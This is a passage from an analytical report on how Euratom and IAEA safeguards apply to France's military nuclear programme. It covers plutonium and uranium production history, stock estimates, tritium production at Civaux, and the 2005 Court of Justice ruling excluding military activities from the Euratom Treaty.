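The IAEA's task is to verify that material in the selected plants is not withdrawn from civil activities "except as provided for" in the agreement. This exception is wide because Article 14 only requires France to tell the IAEA and the Community in advance that it intends to withdraw material. France does not have to give a reason or obtain anyone's consent, and the article sets no minimum notice period. France can also remove a plant from the list at any time, again after telling both bodies.

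France could withdraw a particular stock of plutonium much faster than it could end the whole agreement. To end it, a party must consult the others, conclude that the agreement no longer serves its purpose and give six months' notice.

Article 23 of INFCIRC/290 sets a minimum for the material France must keep under that agreement. Other agreements, including some linked to nuclear supplies, might require IAEA safeguards on material in France. INFCIRC/290 suspends those safeguards while it is in force, but the material under it must always at least match, in quantity and composition, what the other agreements would have covered. For example, if they would have covered 2 tonnes of plutonium and France has placed 5 tonnes of the same composition under INFCIRC/290, France could withdraw 3 tonnes by giving notice but would have to leave the other 2.

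France would breach the agreement if it withdrew material secretly or went below this minimum. The IAEA's governing board could then call on France to remedy the breach. If France did not, the board could report the case under the IAEA's Statute to the United Nations Security Council, where France has a veto. Most other disputes can go to a tribunal of five arbitrators, whose decisions are binding.

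The agreement therefore does more to prevent secret transfers than to prevent military use. If France announced that it was moving a tonne of listed plutonium into warheads, and enough remained to meet the minimum, the IAEA would have no grounds to object.

### How much the IAEA inspects

France's 2022 report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, published by the United Nations, gives figures for both inspectorates. The pandemic reduced inspections in 2020, so the 2019 figures better represent a normal year.

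| | IAEA, 2019 | IAEA, 2020 | Euratom, 2019 | Euratom, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections in France | 23 | 14 | 315 | 249 |
| Person-days of inspection | 110 | 80 | 1,410 | 1,074 |

In 2019, Euratom spent almost thirteen times as many person-days in French plants as the IAEA did. The report does not give the length of the French list, but it names three sites where the IAEA verifies material: the Georges Besse II enrichment plant, parts of the La Hague reprocessing plant and the Melox plant, which makes mixed oxide fuel. Inspections at Georges Besse II are equivalent to those at similar plants in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members, so they give the French plant no advantage over its European competitors.

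The IAEA could do much more under the agreement. For a selected plant that handles more than 5 kilograms of plutonium, the annual limit on routine inspection is the larger of 450 inspector-days and this amount:

30 × √(kilograms of plutonium held or processed in a year, whichever is larger)

A plant that processed 10 tonnes would have a limit of 30 × √10,000 = 3,000 inspector-days. In 2019 the IAEA used 110 person-days in all of France, less than a quarter of the lowest limit for one such plant. The IAEA has good reason to spend its inspectors' time elsewhere, because finding that France had moved plutonium to weapons would not reveal a new nuclear-armed state.

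In its annual conclusion for 2024, the IAEA found that the material it safeguarded in the five nuclear-weapon States had either remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That finding would be true whether France had withdrawn nothing or several tonnes.

Since 1998, France has also voluntarily sent the IAEA an annual statement of its civil plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which goes beyond what INFCIRC/290 requires. A large transfer to weapons could appear in these statements as an unexplained fall in the civil stock, but they cannot show where the material went.

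### The additional protocol

In the 1990s, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and the IAEA's difficulties in North Korea showed that governments could hide material from safeguards inspectors, who had concentrated on what governments declared. The IAEA responded with a model additional protocol, which gives it more information and wider access. France signed its own version in September 1998, and it entered into force on 30 April 2004.

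The French version is mainly a tool for finding secret work in other countries. IRSN's *Non-prolifération nucléaire*, a chapter by the French nuclear safety institute that helped prepare the declarations, lists what France must report, including fuel-cycle research with non-nuclear-weapon States, exports of certain equipment to them, and cooperation planned with them over the next ten years. If another country declared less than France had sold it, the IAEA could notice the difference.

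With at least 24 hours' notice, inspectors may ask to visit any location in France, but only to resolve questions about these declarations or look for signs of secret work by a non-nuclear-weapon State. These purposes do not include checking whether France is making warheads, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it to do.

### The agreement for the other members

Euratom's 26 members other than France are parties to a separate agreement with the Community and the IAEA, in force since 21 February 1977. It covers all their peaceful nuclear material, whether or not a government wants the IAEA to inspect it.

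| | France | The other 26 members |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Civil material that France designates | All material in peaceful activities |
| Removal of material for weapons | Allowed after notice, if the minimum remains | Prohibited |
| Main aim of the additional protocol | Finding secret work in non-nuclear-weapon States | Finding undeclared work in the member itself |

If a German company sends spent fuel to La Hague, the fuel leaves a country where IAEA safeguards are compulsory. Euratom continues to safeguard it, but regular IAEA inspection in France depends on the French list and the IAEA's selection. The European Commission's 2025 safeguards regulation therefore treats shipments between France and the other members much like exports. The operator must notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing a shipment of more than one effective kilogram, which for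 plutonium is one kilogram.

### Conditions that follow the material

A peaceful-use obligation, unlike INFCIRC/290, attaches to particular material and stays with it. Such obligations come from the Community's nuclear cooperation agreements with outside countries. Under Article 77(b) of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission must enforce any safeguards commitments in those agreements.

The Commission tracks this material with codes, which operators must record correctly in their accounts, stock lists, and import and export notifications. If a supplier must consent before the material moves to another country, the shipment has to wait until the Commission confirms that the supplier has agreed. The codes apply only to nuclear material, so reactor parts and other equipment are not tracked under the regulation, even if a supplier sold them on conditions.

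A plant may mix coded and uncoded material unless the supplier's agreement forbids it. The regulation applies a proportionality principle to the mixture. If a plant mixes 60 kilograms of coded uranium with 40 kilograms of otherwise identical uncoded uranium, 60 per cent of the product, by-products, waste and losses carries the obligation. The same principle applies when material is transformed, so an obligation on reactor fuel can pass to the plutonium formed in it.

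A plant can also use pool accounting with the Commission's permission. It reports all the material in the pool under one code and sends the Commission a monthly total for each supplier's obligation. The Commission knows how much of the pool is under each obligation, but not which containers hold that material.

Operators do not have to keep the codes in their records of material they have declared as waste, even if they store it where they could retrieve it. A plant that recovered plutonium from old waste might therefore find it hard to establish which supplier's conditions applied. The regulation still requires the Commission to honour its agreements with suppliers, but missing codes would make that harder.

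### Exchanging obligations between batches

An operator can ask the Commission to move an obligation from one batch of material to another, which can be in a different plant or outside the Community. The two batches must be equivalent. The criteria for equivalence depend on the supplier's agreement and cover quantity, category, isotopic composition, physical and chemical form, and state, such as fresh or irradiated. On the request form, which has applied since 16 December 2025, the operator gives a detailed justification and the intended use of the material after the exchange.

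Suppose two French plants each hold 10 tonnes of identical natural uranium, but only the first plant's uranium is under a peaceful-use obligation.

| | First plant | Second plant | Total without an obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 10 tonnes with the obligation | 10 tonnes without | 10 tonnes |
| After the exchange | 10 tonnes without | 10 tonnes with the obligation | 10 tonnes |

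Although no uranium has moved, France could now use the imported uranium at the first plant for weapons without breaching the obligation, because the same amount at the second plant has to stay in peaceful use. The obligation applies to a quantity of uranium rather than to particular atoms, so the uranium the supplier sold may end up in a warhead.

The condition on isotopic composition matters for plutonium. Without it, an operator could move an obligation from plutonium well suited to weapons to the same weight of less suitable plutonium from power-station fuel. The total under obligation would stay the same, but the weapons programme would gain better material.

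Exchanges can have a larger effect where a plant has mixed its material. Suppose a plant holds 100 kilograms of uniform plutonium, of which 60 per cent is under an obligation. If the proportionality principle applies to every batch, France cannot send any of it to weapons, because 60 per cent of whatever it sent would be under the obligation. Exchanges within the stock could assign the obligation to 60 kilograms and free the other 40. If the principle applies only to the stock as a whole, the operator could separate the two amounts in its accounts without an exchange. The regulation's definition does not make clear which reading is right.

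The Commission may have grounds under the supplier's agreement to refuse an exchange that would free material for warheads, and the regulation lets it attach specific conditions. But Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate by intended use when it applies safeguards. If an exchange met all the supplier's criteria, France could argue that refusing it only because of its military purpose was unlawful.

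### Whether the obligations restrict French weapons work

A peaceful-use obligation restricts the material that carries it much more strictly than the other controls do. France could move 50 kilograms of plutonium with no obligation code from La Hague to a weapons workshop by assigning it to defence and, if it was under INFCIRC/290, notifying the IAEA. If the plutonium carried a peaceful-use obligation, neither step would make the transfer lawful. France would first have to move the obligation to equivalent civil plutonium or obtain the supplier's release.

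Enforcement is harder because, under Article 39, the regulation's rules, including those on codes, stop applying once France assigns material to defence. The Community's promise to the supplier still holds, however, and would be broken as soon as plutonium left civil use for weapons. The Commission could find the breach without inspecting the weapons workshop, because the civil plant's accounts should show both the plutonium's code and its departure. If France assigned imported uranium to defence on arrival, the accounts might show nothing, but the supplier would know what it had shipped and could ask the Commission where it was. The supplier could also stop selling to Europe, which would probably worry France more than an infringement case.

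The obligations do much less to limit the weapons programme as a whole. For example, suppose French power stations need 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and France has 100 tonnes without obligations and imports 900 tonnes with them. If it wants 20 tonnes for weapons, it can import 920 tonnes instead and take the 20 from its unrestricted stock. Every supplier's uranium stays in peaceful use, and France does not need to exchange any obligations.

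Exchanges therefore weaken the link between a supplier and its uranium more than they weaken the limit on French weapons material. They can save France from transporting or separating material, but strictly equivalent exchanges cannot increase the total amount free of obligations. That total would tightly limit a country that had to import all its uranium on peaceful-use terms, but France had uranium deposits of its own when it joined Euratom.

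## How France produced its weapons material

France made most of its weapons material at two state sites in the Rhône valley, producing plutonium at Marcoule and highly enriched uranium at Pierrelatte. It built and paid for both sites itself. It also took plutonium from reactors that supplied electricity to the public, which was the closest overlap between the civil and military programmes.

| Plant | Military product | Dates |
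|---|---|---|
| G1, G2 and G3 reactors, Marcoule | Plutonium | Production from 1956 |
| UP1 reprocessing plant, Marcoule | Separated plutonium | Production ended in 1992 |
| Pierrelatte enrichment plant | Highly enriched uranium | 1967 to 1996 |
| Two Célestin reactors, Marcoule | Tritium, with some plutonium | 1967–68 to 2009 |
| Power reactors of Électricité de France (EDF) | Plutonium | Exact dates uncertain |
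| Phénix fast reactor, Marcoule | Plutonium | Reactor started in 1973 |

### Plutonium from Marcoule

The three G reactors used graphite to slow neutrons and gas to carry away heat. Graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor of this type can run on natural uranium. This made plutonium the quicker route to a bomb for a country without an enrichment plant. According to *Countries*, a survey by the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), large-scale production began in 1956, before the six governments signed the Euratom Treaty.

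Weapon designers want plutonium that is almost entirely plutonium-239, because other isotopes give off more heat and stray neutrons. Weapon-grade plutonium usually contains more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In typical spent fuel from power stations the share is 50 to 60 per cent, and that plutonium is still usable in a weapon. The difference depends largely on how long the fuel stays in the reactor, because plutonium-239 keeps capturing neutrons there and some of it turns into plutonium-240. Weapons programmes therefore remove the fuel early, while power companies leave it in longer to generate more electricity.

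UP1 dissolved the spent fuel and extracted the plutonium with a solvent. By August 1984 it had processed more than 10,000 tonnes of fuel from gas-cooled reactors and recovered over 2.5 tonnes of military plutonium, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. This is hard to reconcile with IPFM's estimate that France produced about 7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium in all. Either UP1 had recovered far more than 2.5 tonnes by then, or another plant separated much of the total, possibly the UP2 reprocessing plant at La Hague, which opened in 1966.

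France exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. The device used plutonium, since Pierrelatte did not produce highly enriched uranium until seven years later. A French briefing, *Fiche AEA 01 Simulation dissuasion nucleaire*, reports 210 tests between that date and January 1996. IPFM estimates that the tests used about a tonne of plutonium, or just under 5 kilograms each on average.

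The Célestin reactors, which started up in 1967 and 1968, mainly made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium increases the power of a nuclear explosion by fusing with deuterium, another form of hydrogen. Reactors make tritium by exposing lithium to neutrons. They can also make plutonium from uranium, and the Célestin reactors produced 700 to 800 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium before they closed in December 2009.

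### Plutonium from EDF and Phénix

EDF, the state electricity company, built its first nuclear power stations with natural-uranium reactors of the same general type as those at Marcoule. These reactors could yield weapon-grade plutonium if the operator removed some of the fuel early. IPFM states without qualification that France used them to produce military plutonium. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists six that it believes made substantial contributions: three at Chinon, two at Saint-Laurent and one at Bugey. It estimates their combined output for the military at 500 to 2,000 kilograms but calls the figure highly uncertain.

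The evidence is more precise for Phénix, a fast reactor, which had no graphite or water to slow its neutrons. Neutrons escaping from its plutonium-fuelled core could turn uranium placed around the core into plutonium. This uranium received fewer neutrons than the core, so the plutonium formed in it was very pure plutonium-239. IPFM estimates that Phénix supplied about 340 kilograms of plutonium to the weapons programme.

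Phénix was a civilian reactor (IPFM, *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors*, 2024). The French nuclear safety authority, ASNR, still lists it among its installations in its report for 2025, alongside EDF's power stations.

On these estimates, EDF's reactors and Phénix together supplied between 840 and 2,340 kilograms, roughly an eighth to a third of the 7 tonnes. If the Célestin reactors added 700 to 800 kilograms, the three G reactors would have made about 4 to 5.5 tonnes, the remainder. Marcoule's own reactors therefore probably made most of the plutonium even if the highest figure for EDF is right, although these sums combine estimates from different sources.

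Under the wording of the treaty, plutonium formed in a power station belonged to the Community until France began to process it specially for defence. Plutonium from EDF's reactors could therefore start as Community property and later become French weapons material.

### Pierrelatte and the European plant

France wanted highly enriched uranium as well as plutonium, partly for thermonuclear weapons. In 1958 the government chose Pierrelatte as the site for an enrichment plant, which it built between 1960 and 1964. The plant used gaseous diffusion. Pumps forced a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 passed through more easily. Each barrier enriched the gas only very slightly, so the gas had to pass through a very large number of them.

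Pierrelatte's four units, for low, medium, high and very high enrichment, entered service between 1964 and 1967. Each unit took in the product of the one before it. Pierrelatte produced highly enriched uranium from 1967 until late June 1996.

In 1955, France had hoped that its neighbours would help pay for such a plant. They eventually helped pay for a civil one, which came too late for the first French bombs. France, Belgium, Italy and Spain signed an agreement in 1972, after an initiative by President Georges Pompidou in late 1969, according to Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant*. Their company, Eurodif, opened the Georges Besse plant on the same site as the military one. *The D&D program of GB1 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Chambon, Bonnetaud and colleagues, 2014) dates the plant's start to 1979 and calls it France's first commercial enrichment plant.

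Eurodif was a venture between interested countries, including Spain, which was not then a member of Euratom. It did not become the common Euratom plant that the CEA had imagined. West Germany, whose money had mattered most in the 1955 plans, instead joined Britain and the Netherlands in Urenco, which enriched uranium with centrifuges. Centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion and have replaced it almost everywhere. Kristensen and Korda list one diffusion plant, at Heping in China, as still operating.

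Eurodif may still have helped the weapons programme indirectly. Pierrelatte closed its low and medium units in November 1982 but went on making highly enriched uranium for more than 13 years. The upper units needed uranium that was already partly enriched. It could have come from an old stock, but Eurodif's new civil plant next door was an obvious source. The dates make this plausible but do not prove it. If the uranium did come from Eurodif, its partners helped to pay for the plant that did much of the enrichment, since most of the effort goes into the first few per cent.

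French industry overlapped with the weapons programme at Pierrelatte. *D&D of the French High Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2003) is a joint paper on dismantling the military plant by the CEA's military division and the civil fuel company COGEMA.

### How much material France has

France stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1992. On 22 February 1996, shortly after its last nuclear test, it announced a permanent end to all production of fissile material for weapons. Pierrelatte produced its last highly enriched uranium that June. The government does not publish the size of its military stocks, so outsiders estimate it from what they know about the plants.

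| Material | Weapons stock | Civil stock under Euratom safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 6 ± 1 tonnes | 99.25 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium not yet used in a reactor | 25 ± 6 tonnes | 3.8 tonnes |

The figures come from IPFM, and SIPRI republishes them in its yearbook, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other. Euratom safeguards about 94 per cent of France's separated plutonium but only about 13 per cent of its highly enriched uranium. Nearly all the civil plutonium comes from power-station fuel, which makes it less attractive for weapons. France also stores about 14 tonnes of Japanese-owned plutonium.

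The plutonium estimate is fairly solid, but the uranium estimate might be several times too high, because Pierrelatte may have had a smaller capacity than analysts had assumed and may have worked effectively for a much shorter time. Philippe and Glaser (2014), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants*, studied a way of reconstructing a diffusion plant's history from the uranium particles that collect inside its equipment. Drawing on their work, Kristensen and Korda note that the stock of weapon-grade uranium could be as low as 6 ± 2 tonnes or 10 ± 2 tonnes.

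The size of France's Cold War arsenal allows a rough check of these estimates. President Nicolas Sarkozy said in 2008 that France would keep fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum. IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials* (2026) estimates that 300 warheads contain about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium and 5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. If older warheads contained similar amounts, France needed about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for its arsenal at its largest. That fits the higher of the two reduced estimates well. The lower estimate can be right only if the older warheads used less uranium on average, which is possible because some designs rely more on plutonium.

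### Whether the exemption let France build the bomb

The dates are strong evidence that the defence exemption did not make France's first bomb possible. France had planned its plutonium production in 1952 and started it in 1956, before the treaty entered into force in January 1958. The first test followed 25 months later. By then the essential reactors were national plants that Euratom had neither designed nor financed.

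The claim is also wrong about why France could lawfully build bombs. It could do so because the negotiators had dropped the rule of exclusively peaceful use that Monnet wanted. The exemption freed France from inspection and from Community title. Without it, inspectors could have entered the weapons workshops, but France could have declared that the plutonium was for bombs, and the inspectors would only have checked that France kept to that declaration.

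A stricter treaty might have banned nuclear weapons outright, but the National Assembly's debate of July 1956 suggests that France would not have ratified it. France would probably have built a bomb anyway, and without Euratom there would have been no European inspectors in French power stations.

That judgement is uncertain. Mollet's government wanted the treaty, and only months before the Assembly debate some French officials had favoured renouncing the bomb. If France had accepted Spaak's moratorium and kept to it, the first test would probably have come later. But unless the moratorium also covered production, France could have used the extra time to make more plutonium at Marcoule.

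The exemption more plausibly helped France to enlarge its arsenal later. EDF needed reactors for electricity anyway, so the weapons programme could obtain plutonium from them without building more reactors of its own. The same is true of Phénix. At the 4 kilograms per warhead that IPFM's estimate implies, these civil reactors supplied enough plutonium for 210 to 585 warheads. A rule of exclusively peaceful use would have made supplying it for weapons unlawful. Inspection alone would at least have revealed how much civil plutonium went to weapons.

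However, most of the saving came at the expense of French electricity customers and taxpayers, who had paid for EDF's reactors and Phénix. The cost did not shift to Germany or the other partners, which is what the CEA had hoped for in 1955. Foreign money came mainly through Eurodif, 19 years after the first test. On balance, the exemption made room for a bomb that France was already building, and then made it easier and cheaper for France to add to its stock in secret.

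### Tritium from Civaux

Half of any stock of tritium decays in 12.3 years. Of the tritium that existed when the Célestin reactors closed in December 2009, only about 38 per cent was left by the end of 2026. A country that wants to keep its thermonuclear warheads working therefore has to make more tritium, even if it has all the plutonium and uranium it needs.

On 18 March 2024, the French armed forces minister announced that EDF would make tritium for the weapons programme at its Civaux power station in western France. The ministry describes this as a long-planned collaboration, under study since the 1990s. The independent World Nuclear Industry Status Report, WNISR (2024), links the plan to the closure of France's Célestin tritium reactors. EDF (2024) presents it as a backup for the state's existing means, and BNN Bloomberg likewise reports that the CEA is the other supplier. On either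 account, the closure made a backup more valuable.

EDF's plan works as follows:

1. The CEA supplies rods of ceramic containing lithium-6, sealed in two layers of metal.
2. When a reactor stops for refuelling, workers put the rods into empty guide tubes in the fuel assemblies.
3. During normal operation, neutrons from the uranium fuel split lithium-6 nuclei into helium and tritium.
4. At the next refuelling, workers remove the rods, and the CEA takes them to its own plants to extract the tritium gas.

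Each Civaux reactor has 205 fuel assemblies with 25 guide tubes apiece. The control rods use 73 of the assemblies, which leaves 3,300 guide tubes in the other 132, and EDF intends to use a small part of these. In April 2024 EDF planned to apply to the nuclear safety authority that September and run a trial in 2025. In March 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, said that President Emmanuel Macron had launched a national programme to secure the supply of tritium.

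EDF maintains that there will be no military production on the site, because nobody will handle tritium there. This understates the site's role, since the tritium forms inside the reactor and the CEA only extracts it elsewhere. EDF also says that the plant will remain under the rules for civil nuclear installations. That claim is better supported, as the ASNR report for 2025 lists both Civaux reactors among these installations.

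The Euratom Treaty's rules on ownership, supply and safeguards do not cover the tritium itself, because tritium is neither a source material nor on the treaty's list of special fissile materials. The Council may add only fissile materials to that list, and tritium cannot sustain a fission chain reaction. The lithium in the rods is not a source material either. France therefore does not need the defence exemption to keep the tritium away from Euratom's inspectors. The treaty's radiation protection rules still matter at a civil plant, because tritium is radioactive.

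The uranium fuel at Civaux, by contrast, belongs to the Community and remains under safeguards. The exemption cannot cover it because nobody has specially processed it for defence. Community property would therefore provide the neutrons to make a weapons ingredient, while inspectors doing their usual checks could confirm that all the uranium was still there and find nothing wrong.

The rule on declared use might still apply. If EDF declared that it used the fuel only to generate electricity, the Commission could argue that making tritium was a second, undeclared use. EDF could reply that the fuel stayed in the reactor and was used only as fuel. It could avoid the argument by declaring both purposes.

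Supplier countries' conditions could be a more serious obstacle. A promise not to use uranium for any military purpose would probably stop EDF from using it to make tritium, though a promise only to keep it out of weapons would not. IPFM reports that American reactors producing tritium may not burn uranium from civilian enrichment plants and use diluted military uranium instead. France could similarly fuel Civaux with uranium that carries no peaceful-use obligations, or ask the Commission to exchange obligations between batches.

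### A larger arsenal

The ceiling of 300 warheads lasted from 2008 until 2026, and Presidents François Hollande and Macron both confirmed it. SIPRI (2026) estimates that France had about 290 warheads in January 2026, with 280 deployed and 10 stored. Up to 80 retired warheads were probably also awaiting dismantling.

On 2 March 2026, Macron announced at the Île Longue submarine base that France would increase its number of warheads and work with eight European countries to help protect the continent, according to AFP's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* (2026). By late October the number of countries had risen to ten. *Десять стран Европы присоединились к "ядерному зонтику" Франции* (Бережная, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that France will resume producing warheads and stop disclosing the size of its arsenal.

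Producing warheads does not require new plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Vautrin told a French newspaper that France had kept the material from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War and had a "fully sufficient stockpile" for the new ones. Cartier (2026), in *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières*, asked whether the stocks at Valduc, the CEA's weapons site in Burgundy, would be enough.

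The answer depends mainly on the uranium estimate. This table uses IPFM's figures for the material in 300 warheads and assumes that new warheads will need the same amounts:

| Estimated stock | Total number of warheads it could supply |
|---|---|
| 6 tonnes of plutonium | 1,500 |
| 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | 1,500 |
| 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | 600 |
| 6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | 360 |

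A warhead of this kind needs both materials, so the scarcer one limits how many France can build. France could multiply its arsenal by five with 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, but with 6 tonnes it could add only about 70 warheads to its current 290. Vautrin's assurance could be true in either case, because the government has not announced how many warheads it wants.

The Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* argues that France has enough reserve material for some additional warheads, but that the 1996 halt in production limits a large expansion. On IPFM's main estimate, France is very far from that limit, which is also partly a matter of policy. France's present civil enrichment plant, Georges Besse II, has a capacity of 7.5 million separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Making 5 tonnes of uranium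 enriched to 90 per cent, enough for 300 warheads, takes about 1 million units, or about seven weeks of the plant's capacity, if the waste contains 0.25 per cent uranium-235. The plant makes power-station fuel and would need substantial changes to produce weapons uranium, so the comparison only illustrates the scale of civil enrichment.

The decision to reuse old material also affects how the treaty's unclear rules for dismantled weapons apply. As Article 84 is worded, material should have returned to safeguards once it had left a warhead and was no longer part of an operational plan. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) finds that the only French highly enriched uranium under safeguards is the 3.8 tonnes France has declared civilian. France therefore kept the uranium from its dismantled warheads outside Euratom's control for decades, whether or not a secret plan covered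 it.

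## The Court of Justice places military uses outside the treaty

Article 84 exempts certain defence material from safeguards, but the Euratom Treaty's other chapters contain no matching exemption. For 48 years the Court of Justice did not have to decide whether those chapters apply to military work. Verdú Baeza (2006), in *TJCE*, a Spanish commentary on the Court's rulings, finds this surprising given the controversy over French nuclear tests. The cases that settled the question concerned Britain and were about radioactive waste and public safety.

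### Warhead waste in the English courts

The dispute arose over the treaty's health chapter, Articles 30 to 39, which does not mention defence. Under this chapter the Council sets basic standards to protect workers and the public from ionising radiation. Governments measure radioactivity in the air, water and soil, and tell the Commission how they plan to dispose of radioactive waste.

In 1994 the British MP Llew Smith asked which Ministry of Defence activities the health chapter covered. The minister answered that it covered none, because the treaty "does not apply to military activities" (Hansard, *Euratom Treaty*).

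Two opponents of nuclear weapons challenged that position. In March 2000 the Environment Agency authorised the disposal of radioactive waste from Aldermaston and Burghfield, where Britain's Trident warheads are designed, made and serviced. According to CMS's *Trident nuclear missiles and environment law*, the challengers were Emanuela Marchiori, an Italian living in Reading, and a company that had grown out of the Nuclear Awareness Group.

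Estates Gazette's *R v The Environment Agency, ex parte Marchiori and another* shows why the treaty mattered. A Euratom directive of 1980 contained a "justification" test, which required the benefits of an activity to outweigh the harm from its radiation. If the test applied to warheads, an environmental regulator might have to decide whether Britain's nuclear deterrent was worth having.

The High Court dismissed the challenge in March 2001, holding that the treaty dealt only with civil waste, according to the case summary *Regina (Marchiori and Another) v Environmental Agency*. The Commission rejected that interpretation in September, but the British government kept to its own interpretation, as Hansard (2001) records. The protesters lost again in the Court of Appeal on 25 January 2002 (*Marchiori v The Environment Agency*). The issues in the litigation included the treaty's scope and whether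 a court can review the merits of the Trident programme, according to the law report *R (Marchiori) v. Environment Agency* (2021).

English courts could not decide what the treaty meant for other member states, and the Commission took the British government to the Court of Justice. Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* (2003) describes one of its complaints, which concerned waste from refitting and refuelling nuclear submarines at Devonport. The leading case concerned a much smaller source of waste.

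### The Jason reactor

From 1962 to 1996 the Ministry of Defence ran a reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London. The navy used it to train staff and support research on submarine propulsion. Jason produced 10 kilowatts of heat; a large power-station reactor produces roughly 300,000 times as much.

Britain told the Commission that it was decommissioning Jason but refused to supply data on the waste. Article 37 requires each government to give the Commission "general data" on any plan for disposing of radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the plan might contaminate another member's water, soil or airspace. The Commission then has six months to give an opinion.

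In Case C-61/03 the Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was an indivisible objective. According to InforMEA, the Commission concluded that Article 37 had to cover every source of danger, including military installations. This argument has force, because contaminated water does the same harm whether it comes from a navy or an electricity company.

The Court's recent case law also favoured a broad reading. In 1998 the Council approved Euratom's accession to the Nuclear Safety Convention with a declaration about the Community's powers. The Commission asked the Court to annul a paragraph that described those powers too narrowly (Case C-29/99, BAILII). The Court annulled the paragraph in 2002 and refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between protecting public health and making sources of radiation safe, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The health chapter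 could therefore support laws on the safety of nuclear plants.

Britain, supported by France, replied that the whole treaty covered only civil uses of nuclear energy. Both governments pointed to the treaty that created the European Economic Community (EEC), which the same six states had signed on the same day. The EEC Treaty had exceptions to protect defence interests, such as Article 223 on essential security interests and the arms trade. The two governments argued that nuclear weapons were at least as sensitive as ordinary arms, so the founders could not conceivably have given up all protection for them without saying so. In their view, the Euratom Treaty lacked such exceptions because it never applied to military activities.

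Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed advised the Court to find against Britain. He argued that governments had to supply data on decommissioned military reactors unless this would compromise "the essential interests of national security", and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Court was expected to agree. This exception would have worked as a derogation, so Britain would have had to hand over ordinary information about Jason but could have withheld the sensitive parts, subject to judicial review.

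The thirteen judges of the Grand Chamber rejected this advice on 12 April 2005. Their reasoning had four main steps:

1. The treaty's preamble refers to peace, prosperity and the peaceful development of atomic energy, which shows that the treaty has a non-military character.
2. Applying the treaty to military installations, research programmes and other activities could endanger members' essential defence interests.
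3. Unlike the EEC Treaty, the Euratom Treaty has no derogations designed to protect those interests.
4. Military activities must therefore lie outside the treaty altogether.

The Court dismissed the action and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to fulfil its health and safety* (2005). The ruling's reasoning also defeated the complaint about Devonport, because waste from naval submarines was as military as waste from Jason.

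### What missing exceptions can prove

The Court infers from the lack of a military exception that the treaty does not cover military activities. Lawyers usually draw the opposite conclusion from a missing exception. If a traffic code has no exception for ambulances, ambulances must obey the speed limit. The Court's inference works only if the founders would never have let the treaty apply to military activities without an exception. In that case, they must have left the exception out because they thought the treaty did not cover those activities.

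Good evidence supports this premise for France and its weapons. After ministers' guarantees to the National Assembly in July 1956, a treaty that gave the Commission broad powers over weapons work would probably have failed in Paris.

The premise is weaker for health protection. In his October 1956 letter to Mollet, the defence minister Bourgès-Maunoury accepted the radiation standards for military work, as long as France checked compliance itself. It was therefore conceivable that a government with a weapons programme would accept some European health rules for it.

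Bourgès-Maunoury had also wanted derogations wherever the general clauses would hamper military work, but the health chapter has none. The negotiators may have believed that the chapter did not cover military work, as the Court concluded, or they may have thought its duties too light to interfere. A duty to send "general data" about waste fits the second explanation quite well.

The letter gives only one minister's position five months before the signing, so it cannot prove what all six governments intended. In *A Fresh Look at the 2005 Commission v. United Kingdom Judgment*, Lattanzi (2023) re-examines the case using the treaty's drafting papers in the European Union's archives. Lattanzi notes that the parties relied on such papers and that the Court itself interpreted the treaty historically, which raises the question of how far judges should do the work of historians.

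Geelhoed's solution also had a textual problem, because the health chapter contains no exception for national security. He would have read a derogation into the treaty, while the Court read in a limit on the treaty's scope. The choice between them depends partly on whether the rest of the treaty treats defence as within its scope.

### Secrets under Articles 24 to 27

Four articles on secrecy, in the treaty's chapter on sharing knowledge, refer directly to defence. In the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, they work as follows:

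- Article 24 covers information from the Community's own research programme. If disclosure could harm a member's defence interests, the Commission gives the information a provisional security grading. Governments have three months to respond, and the strictest grading that any of them requests then applies.
- Article 25 covers patent applications that governments report to the Commission. A government can ask for a security grading for defence reasons. The Commission needs that government's consent before it passes the application on to companies, and the government may refuse "only for defence reasons".
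- Article 26 prevents a government that has had an invention classified from blocking patent applications for it in other member states. For information classified under Article 24, applications outside the Community need the consent of every member.
- Article 27 makes the government that asked for secrecy responsible for any compensation due to the applicant under national law.

Article 25 looks very much like a derogation for defence. It allows the Commission to share inventions but lets a government object on limited grounds. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the treaty has no derogations specifically intended to protect national defence.

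The strongest argument for the ruling is that civil work can produce military secrets. If a university laboratory found a cheaper way to separate plutonium from spent fuel, the treaty would cover the research because it is civil, but the result could help a weapons programme. Articles 24 to 27 protect defence interests in such cases, so they would be necessary even if the treaty did not apply to weapons laboratories.

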